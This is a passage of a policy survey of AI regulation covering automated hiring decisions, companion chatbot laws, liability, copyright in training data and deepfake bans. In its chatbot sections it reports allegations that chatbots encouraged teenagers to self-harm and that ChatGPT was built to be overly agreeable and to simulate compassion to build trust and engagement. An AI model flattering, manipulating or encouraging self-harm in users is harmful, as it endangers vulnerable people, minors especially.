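Much also depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1 and that were still in draft in late October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.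 A pending lawsuit by x.AI, the company Elon Musk founded, might delay the new law too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### California and Connecticut

California has similar rules on automated decisions, but no AI act. Its consumer privacy statute required regulators to write the rules, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two and finds that California covers fewer systems but gives people more control over those systems.

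| | Colorado, 2024 act (never in force) | Colorado, 2026 act | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice beforehand | Yes, with a description of the system | Yes, but a public posting is enough | Yes, with details of how the system works |
| Opt-out | Only where the privacy statute gave one | No | Yes, or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| Explanation | Principal reasons for a refusal | The decision and the software's role in it | How the system used the person's data, and its output |
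| Correction | Yes | Yes, except predictions and scores | Under the general privacy statute |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | As an alternative to the opt-out |
| Impact assessment | Yearly | No | Yes, under the same set of privacy regulations |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Left to existing law | Left to existing law |

California's rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. If the warehouse were in Los Angeles, the rules would not cover the software as long as a manager knew how to interpret the ranking, weighed it with other relevant information and had the authority to depart from it. This is close to the European "solely" test, though California requires more human involvement than a clerk's glance. Even if the ranking were fully automated, she might not be able to opt out or appeal.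 An employer doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the system only to assess ability to do the job and the system doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

The privacy statute also limits the rules to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Those thresholds make sense for a law about large stores of data, but a small employer can reject someone just as unfairly as a large one. Colorado's 2026 act has no size threshold and covers non-profits.

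Connecticut's experience shows that amending an old law can be much easier than passing a new one. Senate Bill 2, a separate AI bill considered in 2025, began as a broad framework for high-risk systems. Gluck and colleagues report that the Senate passed it only after cutting it back mainly to transparency, and it still did not become law. Senate Bill 1295, which amended the state's privacy statute, became law. The existing right to opt out of profiling had applied to "solely" automated decisions, and the amendment removed that limit. It also let people question the result of a significant automated decision and ask for the reason behind it.

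The pattern extended beyond Connecticut. No state enacted a new stand-alone law on high-risk AI or automated decisions in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed one. According to Gluck and colleagues, states created substantive duties of this kind only by changing existing laws. Path dependence would predict this, but industry opposition to broad AI bills would have produced much the same result.

### Notice and choice

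Most of the surviving duties involve disclosure. Gluck and colleagues ask whether this revives notice and choice, a regulatory model in which firms disclose what they do and individuals decide whether to accept it. The model has long been central to American privacy law. Privacy advocates complain that it leaves consumers to read the notices and act on them, while companies complain that it blocks harmless or useful uses of data whenever someone has not consented.

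The companies' complaint has less force against Colorado's 2026 act, which does not require anyone's consent. The advocates' complaint has more force, because the act gives applicants notice but hardly any choice. An applicant who sees a sign saying that the employer uses ranking software can apply anyway or look for another job, but looking elsewhere helps little if other warehouses use similar software.

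Consumer and labour advocates nevertheless support disclosure for AI, because people who know that software was involved can better use their existing rights under civil rights, consumer protection and privacy law. This argument is more convincing for a notice sent after a refusal than for one posted beforehand, because a rejected applicant has a reason to read it. The later notice also helps with the step that Felstiner and colleagues called blaming, since the applicant learns that a system was used and has a way to find out who made it.

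Whether she can act on that knowledge depends on which right she wants to use. If the employer relied on someone else's criminal record, the notice may be all she needs. But to show that the software disadvantages women as a group, she needs figures about other applicants. Draft privacy rules in New Jersey come closer to providing those figures, because they would require companies to disclose any evaluation of their profiling for accuracy, fairness or bias. A company that has never done such an evaluation would have little to disclose, so disclosure works better alongside a duty to test.

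### Predictive and generative systems

Ranking software is much easier to test than a chatbot. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) argue that policymakers spent a decade designing their regulatory tools around predictive AI, which developers train for one task using examples with known answers. A developer might train a hiring tool on past applicants, labelled by whether they became good employees. Generative AI, which underlies general-purpose models, learns broader patterns, for example by filling in missing words across vast amounts of text.

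Predictive systems mostly help people make decisions, so they raise similar worries about fairness, privacy and due process whether they screen tenants or borrowers, and one set of rules can cover them all. Generative systems have no such common purpose. The same model may produce unsuitable material when it writes children's stories and introduce security flaws when a programmer uses it. A legislator who wants one rule for every use can base it on little except technical features, such as the computation used in training. Wang and Barocas call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

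Of the methods taken from privacy and discrimination law, the impact assessment is the least suited to general-purpose models. To test a hiring tool, an evaluator can hold back some of the data from training, compare the tool's predictions with the known results, and check whether the errors fall more heavily on one group. Another evaluator with the same data should get the same answer. A general-purpose model has no single task to score, so evaluators use sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities, which often differ greatly from what people do with the model. Small changes in instructions or further training can also alter its behaviour considerably. Wang and Barocas conclude that testing a model in isolation can't reliably reveal the harms of its eventual uses.

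Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when an employer uses a general-purpose model. The developer of a hiring tool knows what it is for and often works with the employer to build it, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may never hear of the employer. Courts are generally reluctant to hold anyone liable for harm they could not have foreseen.

Suppose the Denver manager skips the specialist software, pastes the applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. The 2026 act exempts general chatbots if their terms forbid using their output in consequential decisions and nobody markets or intends them for that purpose. The manager plainly intends that use, so the exemption probably doesn't cover the employer, which would owe the applicant her notices. But the chatbot's developer owes the employer documentation only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed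 the model for such decisions. The employer would have to explain the ranking even if the developer had told it nothing about using the chatbot for hiring, and the act requires the employer to pass on only the technical details it has received.

Wang and Barocas would have legislators regulate the uses and consequences of generative AI first, and do not conclude that it needs a single statute of its own. For hiring, this means something like Colorado's approach. They accept rules based on technical features such as computing power only as a last resort, where rules about use are impractical, the danger is severe and plausible, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They also recommend examining the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, including barriers that have nothing to do with AI. These priorities are sensible, but they help legislators less with the hardest cases, because the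 evidence that a catastrophic danger is plausible may have to come from the same model-level tests that Wang and Barocas distrust.

### Harms without a decision

Privacy law works best as a model when an identifiable organisation makes a decision about an identifiable person using data that someone can check. It can expose a false debt on a credit file or an employer's use of information from a source the applicant never expected. It is weaker when the data are correct but the prediction is unfair. Colorado, for example, lets people correct the facts behind a score but not the score itself. Privacy law also only partly addresses group discrimination unless the law requires someone to compare results across groups.

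Many harms from AI involve no such decision. The grandfather who sent $9,000 to a caller with a cloned voice had not applied for anything, so he would receive no notice and have nothing to appeal. A model that helped someone design a pathogen would fall outside Colorado's 2026 act for the same reason, and perhaps also because it need not process anyone's personal data. The act's duties on developers also would not apply to a company that used such a model only internally, because they begin when a developer makes a system available to others for decisions about people.

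## Consumer protection and liability applied to chatbots and other AI products

Laws on automated decisions do little for the family of a teenager harmed by conversations with a chatbot. Two older bodies of law, consumer protection and liability, might do more. Consumer protection law forbids businesses from treating customers unfairly or deceptively. Liability law makes a company pay for harm it caused through negligence or by selling a defective product. American states have drawn on both to regulate companion chatbots.

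### What someone has to prove

Under federal consumer law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Most states have similar statutes. In a deception case, a regulator generally doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any customer suffered harm.

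Deception claims about AI are often easier to bring than unfairness claims. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children while its own tests suggest otherwise, the regulator can compare the advertisement with the tests without explaining how the model works. Deception is harder to prove against a company that promises little, although leaving out an important fact can also deceive. An unfairness claim doesn't depend on a promise, but the regulator must weigh injuries against benefits, which is difficult when the same chatbot harms a few users and helps many.

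In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused an injury of a kind it could have foreseen. In a product liability case, the injured person must show that a defect caused the injury. The defect may be a manufacturing error, a bad design or a missing warning. In many American states, proving a bad design requires showing that the company could reasonably have used a safer one.

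Chatbot defects are hard to prove because nobody specifies the replies in advance. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and a plaintiff can't tell from one appalling answer which design choice produced it. Plaintiffs have a stronger case when they challenge features the company chose, such as flattery or the lack of an age check, because a safer alternative is easy to describe. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims of this kind proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, but did not decide whether the design was defective.

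Foreseeability is easier to show against a companion chatbot company than against the developer of a general-purpose model, because a company that offers artificial friendship to teenagers should expect that some of them may talk about suicide. An AI system's output can also be evidence that a company foresaw a risk. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) describes litigation against Uber over a sexual assault. The company's model had flagged the passenger's ride as high-risk, but Uber neither reassigned the driver nor warned her.

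Causation is probably the hardest element to prove when a user self-harms. Suicide rarely has a single cause. American courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between the death and anyone else's negligence, though they recognise exceptions. A chatbot company can also point to illness, trouble at home or the user's efforts to get round a safeguard. But there is often a word-for-word record of the conversation, which courts usually don't have when the bad advice came from a friend.

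### The first chatbot laws

New York and California passed laws in 2025 that avoid some of these problems. New York's law (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025) took effect that November, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Both laws require companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't human and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis line.

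New York requires companies to tell every user that they are talking to an AI, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. California follows deception law more closely and generally requires this notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The state also requires companies to always notify users they know are minors and to remind them every three hours to take a break. Companies must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

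A prosecutor can show that a company had no protocol without proving that its chatbot was defective. A Californian who sues must still show that the violation injured them, but can then collect $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

Neither law required companies to check users' ages. California's protections for minors applied only when a company knew that a user was a minor, which gave companies some reason not to find out. New York's law excluded systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that this exempts its product, even if lonely people use it as a friend.

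### Wider duties in 2026

By the middle of 2026, eleven states had chatbot laws and a twelfth was about to have one. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) found that all twelve had the same basic structure, with notices and self-harm controls for everyone and extra protections for minors. They regulate the operator, which is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company built the underlying model. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover publicly available services that primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not the company markets them as companions.

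States disagreed more about parental oversight and individuals' right to sue. Brennen found that Republican-supported bills were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado will require parental tools for all account holders under 18, while Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa require them for children under 13 and, depending on the risk, for older minors. Washington and Oregon let individuals sue, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Oregon adds damages set by statute. Some proposals were much harsher. One in Tennessee, listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), would make certain chatbot behaviour a Class A felony.

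California and New York then passed second laws that went well beyond their first.

| | New York, 2025 | California, 2025 | California, 2026 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Those able to meet a user's social needs | Same as in 2025 | Most chatbots that hold a continuing conversation |
| Self-harm | Detection and referral to a crisis line | Protocol and referral to a crisis line | For children, also notice to a parent or a direct link to a helpline | Ban on encouraging minors to self-harm |
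| Age check | No | No | Age signal from the device or app store, or child protections for everyone | Yes, with a method that needs no government ID |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Anyone injured | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Attorney general |
| Penalties or damages | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per child for intentional violations; actual damages for families | Up to $25,000 per violation |

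California's 2026 law began as a proposal to make companies assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it. Brennen expected the proposal to extend chatbot law significantly if it passed. It passed by votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

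A year earlier Newsom had vetoed the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Adam's Law instead requires operators, from July 2027, to assess each new or substantially modified chatbot before release and take reasonable steps against the risks they find. They must look for foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination (CalMatters, 2026). Although this duty applies before anyone is hurt, its list of harms comes almost entirely from existing law.

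The law also limits children by default to an hour per session and two hours a day, and requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or excessively flattering them. If a company learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which should help families prove causation.

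Legislators removed two stronger provisions before passing the bill: a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of these harms to children, and punitive damages. Families can sue over actual harm from a missing crisis protocol or a failure to take the required measures against harmful replies. Only public prosecutors can pursue a company for a careless risk assessment. Independent audits need not begin until 2029, or until 2032 for companies with revenue under $500 million.

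New York's bill also changed before it became law. As introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" when talking to minors and let injured people sue. If a chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm and the user then did so, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28 relies on the attorney general to enforce it, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

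The signed law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, bars companies from offering twelve kinds of feature to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* gives pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm as examples. The new law also closes the gap in the 2025 law by exempting a research or technical assistant only if it can't discuss anything else. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, contrasts the outright ban with the "reasonable measures" other states require. Violations of a ban are easier to prove, since the attorney general need not show that the company was careless. But the ban restricts what a chatbot may express to a minor, so it probably invites a stronger First Amendment challenge than a law about notices.

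### General consumer law

States can also act without a chatbot statute. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 mainly prevents companies that break consumer law from defending themselves by blaming their generative AI for a misleading statement. The act also requires businesses to disclose their use of AI, a requirement legislators narrowed in 2025. Ordinary businesses must now disclose it when a customer clearly asks, and licensed professionals such as doctors must do so unprompted in high-risk exchanges. A separate 2025 law restricts mental-health chatbots, for instance by limiting the sale of what users tell them.

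Consumer-protection bills on AI often fail. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills in five leading states, lists several failed bills in Illinois and Massachusetts that would have treated the undisclosed use of chatbots as consumer deception.

The same tracker lists no new law on health insurers' use of AI in those five states by August 3, although Brennen names Iowa and Washington among the other states that enacted one. California already had Senate Bill 1120 of 2024, which lets insurers use AI to review requests for treatment but allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Consumer law suits this problem well, because the patient knows that the insurer refused and a regulator already supervises the insurer. But a doctor with a long queue of refusals may only glance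 at each one.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts under general consumer statutes. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, and that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that a similar strategy had won $942 million from Meta. The design allegations would fit a product liability case, but suing over deception may spare the states from having to prove what caused any one death.

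### AI as a product

Other proposals would directly settle whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would make AI systems products under federal law. Injured people, states and the US attorney general could sue a developer over an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Companies could not avoid liability through their terms of service. Unlike most state chatbot laws, the bill puts the main responsibility on the firm that built the system. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation.

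The European Union has gone further by expressly including software in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A company is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, and the supplier of a defective component, such as a model inside another firm's app, can also be liable. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

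The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

These advantages apply only to claims for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. The grandfather who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice could not use the directive, because his loss was purely financial. A job applicant whose only complaint was discrimination could not use it either.

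A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped more of these people. It dealt with fault rather than defects, and covered any damage that national law recognised. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants whom the product directive doesn't cover must therefore rely mostly on ordinary national rules of proof.

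### Which harms reach federal judges

Yu and Hutson wanted to see which disputes involving AI American courts already handle, so they searched a government archive for federal opinions with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. They found 727, dated between 2006 and April 2026, and discarded 168 in which AI was not central. They developed categories by reading samples, used an AI model to classify the rest, and checked 50 of its classifications by hand.

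Of the remaining 559 opinions, 217 were about the use of AI in litigation, such as a party filing documents a chatbot had written. The other 342 were about disputes over AI outside the courtroom.

| Subject of the dispute | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 |
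| Competition | 18 |

The consumer cases involved lost money more often than one might expect from the debate about chatbots. Many concerned false claims about what an AI product could do, and some of the plaintiffs were investors. In one case, the Federal Trade Commission sued Click Profit, which had claimed to use AI to pick profitable goods to sell online.

Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for 147 incidents, about 15 percent of the total, but only 22 opinions. Another 261 incidents involved failures or safety problems in AI systems, which had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Yu and Hutson conclude that outcomes in federal court depend more on which harms existing statutes recognise than on where AI causes harm.

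That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The search missed opinions that use only the word "algorithm", which may be common in discrimination cases, and it left out state courts, where the eight attorneys general sued OpenAI. Only one person matched the two sets of categories. An opinion also may not be a final judgment. Yu and Hutson note that many cases fail on preliminary questions, such as whether the plaintiff agreed to arbitration, before a judge considers what the AI did.

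JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* reports that wiretapping claims over recorded chatbot conversations rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. Federal wiretap law allows damages without proof of financial loss, so a customer suing a company for recording a chat may have an easier case than someone whom a chatbot persuaded to do something dangerous.

### Injured users and released products

Consumer and liability law work best when a known person used a product that a known company released. The user or a relative can complain, the conversation can be used as evidence, and a court can order the company to pay or to change a feature. Companies also have a reason to fix problems before anyone sues, especially when earlier injuries have made similar ones foreseeable.

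The same laws do little about a model that no customer uses. Adam's Law excludes chatbots that a company offers only to its own staff, New York exempts internal business use, and the EU directive applies only to products on the market. Liability may also deter too little when the possible harm exceeds what any company could pay.

Some of the states' demands in the OpenAI cases would take consumer law past these limits. Xinhua reports that the states seek to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes another complaint that has little to do with children. Consumer statutes give judges almost no guidance on how to test a model's values, or on why misleading advertisements for one product should justify controls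 on research into another. If a judge restricted development anyway, the order could apply to internal models that no consumer had ever used.

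## Copyright and likeness law applied to training data and deepfakes

Copyright law, unlike consumer law, can apply to a model that no customer has ever used. A developer has to copy text, pictures or music to train on them, and that copying can be unlawful even if the model is never released. But copyright only governs where the material came from. A developer that paid for every chemistry paper in its training data would comply, regardless of what information about nerve agents its model could then produce.

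### A property right with organised owners

When Sam Altman testified before the US Senate in May 2023, few senators knew what they wanted to do about AI. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023) gives artists' rights as its example of an issue that lawmakers, companies and policy experts agreed Congress could act on.

Copyright already had all six parts of a harm category. The injury is an unauthorised copy, the victim owns the work, and whoever copied it is liable even without meaning any harm. Copying is also a discrete act, and the evidence may be a list of files on the company's servers, so nobody has to work out why a model gave a particular reply. American owners who registered their works in time can claim at least $750 per work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Rijo (2026) reports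 in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the minimum rate, damages would be $8.1 billion, although some works may not qualify and a court could count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

The owners were also organised. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes 56 briefs that outsiders filed in the same litigation. Trade bodies for newspapers, book publishers and record labels supported the plaintiffs, as did the actors' and screenwriters' unions. Most of these groups had been lobbying for decades before anyone trained a chatbot. Job applicants rejected by ranking software have no comparable groups to represent them. Organised groups also supported OpenAI, including library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights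 group.

Rights holders want broader protection than copyright gives them. Michael Huppe, the head of SoundExchange, which collects royalties for musicians, told Bloomberg Government that AI companies could not go on to "scrape all this protected content and displace all of these creative industries". Copyright restricts scraping because it involves copying, but displacement is a form of competition, which copyright mostly allows.

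### Fair use in American courts

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it transforms the work into something new; the nature of the work; how much the copier took; and the effect on the market for the work. Developers usually copy whole works, so the argument over training is mostly about purpose and market effect.

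In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers on training, two days apart and for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He compared the authors' fear of a flood of competing books to complaining that schools teach children to write. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model can produce far more competing works than schoolchildren can, a harm lawyers call market dilution. He still ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had not produced evidence of this harm, but he suggested that authors with better evidence would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depended on its own facts.

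Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over its library of pirated books, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that this comes to about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals followed. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the deal sets no precedent on training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought one copy of each book and scanned it would owe the authors nothing more.

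The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used material derived from those headnotes to train a competing search tool. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, left fair use to a jury in 2023, but changed his mind and rejected the defence in 2025. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that result in what it called an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

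*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court saw a fast-growing market for licensing headnotes as training text, even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed its own to others. That reasoning could help almost any large copyright owner. It is also somewhat circular, because owners lose licence fees only if developers need a licence, which is what the court is deciding.

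The ruling's reach is uncertain. The court noted that Ross's tool found existing judgments and could not write anything. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning also threatens chatbot developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to an earlier step, the finding that the headnotes were protected by copyright. There are a limited number of ways to summarise a point of law, and copyright is not supposed to give anyone control of the point itself.

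The largest test is still to come in about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide fair use without a trial. Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported in late November that the written arguments were complete and that he had yet to schedule a hearing. The companies say that their models learn from the works and don't reproduce them. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and repeating them in a chatbot's answers probably is not.

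The Justice Department has backed OpenAI on grounds that have little to do with authors. It told Judge Stein that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*) and that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The *Times* replied that the companies can simply pay. Stein can consider public benefit, but he cannot set up an industry-wide licence at a fixed price, which might suit both sides better than a win for either. Congress could, as it did in 1909 for piano rolls and other mechanical copies of songs.

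### An opt-out in Europe, a general permission in Japan

The European Union addressed the question in a 2019 copyright directive, before chatbots were popular. The directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. The first lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot object. The second lets anyone else, including a company, copy such works for mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

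The opt-out reverses the usual rule, under which copying requires the owner's permission. An illustrator can put an instruction to web crawlers on her own site, but she can't easily put one on a bookshop's page that shows her covers. An opt-out also comes too late for a model that has already trained on her work.

The EU's AI Act, which borrows most of its structure from product safety law, added two copyright duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs, and they must publish a summary of the content they trained on. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Under the Commission's template, the summary should list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. The illustrator might learn from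 the summary that a developer had scraped a site where her pictures appeared, but not whether the developer had trained on them.

The text and data mining exception may also be narrower than developers hoped. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could repeat them. The court held that the exception covers copying works for analysis, but not storing them in the model.

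Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that does not involve enjoying what the work expresses. Owners cannot opt out. The Act does not allow uses that would "unreasonably prejudice" the owner's interests, such as copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. In 2024, guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs indicated that competition from new works in a similar style would not normally count as such prejudice. Training on the same scraped portfolio could therefore be lawful in Japan, unlawful in France if the artist had opted out, and legally unsettled in the United States.

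### Voices, faces and intimate images

Copyright law is poorly suited to deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, video or audio of real people. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer, and copyright doesn't cover faces or voices, so a woman whose portrait someone has turned into pornography may have no copyright claim. Legislators have instead used likeness law and criminal law.

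Tennessee passed its likeness statute in 1984, when control of the late Elvis Presley's image had become valuable. The ELVIS Act, which extended that statute to voices, formally protects every individual and lets record companies sue on behalf of their artists. The proposed federal NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar national right that passes to a person's heirs. It would also require online services to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint, with exceptions for news, satire and parody.

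Both texts apply to some toolmakers, but not many. The ELVIS Act covers software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce people's likenesses or voices without authorisation, and the federal proposal has a similar limit. The company that cloned the granddaughter's voice could argue that this isn't its software's primary purpose, because some customers use it to make audiobooks.

| | Whom it protects | What it restricts | Who has the duty | Enforcer |
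|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee, 2024) | Anyone with a recognisable voice or likeness | Unauthorised use, including simulation | Publishers of the imitation; makers of some tools | Mainly the individual or a record company, in court |
| NO FAKES Act (proposed) | Any individual, then the heirs | Unauthorised digital replicas | Publishers, online services and makers of some tools | The individual or another rights holder, in court |
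| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal, 2025) | People shown in intimate images | Publication without consent | The person who posts; the platform | Federal prosecutors; the FTC |
| EU nudification ban (December 2026) | Identifiable people, and children | AI systems that make intimate images without consent | Providers and users of the system | National authorities |

Restrictions on intimate deepfakes won much wider support in Congress than restrictions on other deepfakes. At Senate hearings in September 2023, senators discussed labels, watermarks and bans for manipulated media. Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* records that several worried about the First Amendment, since a ban on fake videos of politicians could also cover satire. Few people would raise that objection to a ban on fake nude pictures of a classmate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers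 such images, passed the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a convincing fake. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or that the defendant intended it to. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has warned that platforms short of time will take down lawful material without checking it. The act's criminal provisions cover only publishing and threatening to publish, so making a fake image and keeping it private is not a crime under the act, and neither is selling the app used to make it.

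The EU's ban, which began to apply on December 2, 2026, targets the app. Legislators added it to the AI Act's short list of forbidden practices. It covers systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Providers of general image generators must also build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Although the prohibition is new, its consent test comes almost word for word from the GDPR. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, gives the test as "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

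NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. It is too soon to judge the law, but large fines may do little to deter an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe.

### A model trained only on licensed pictures

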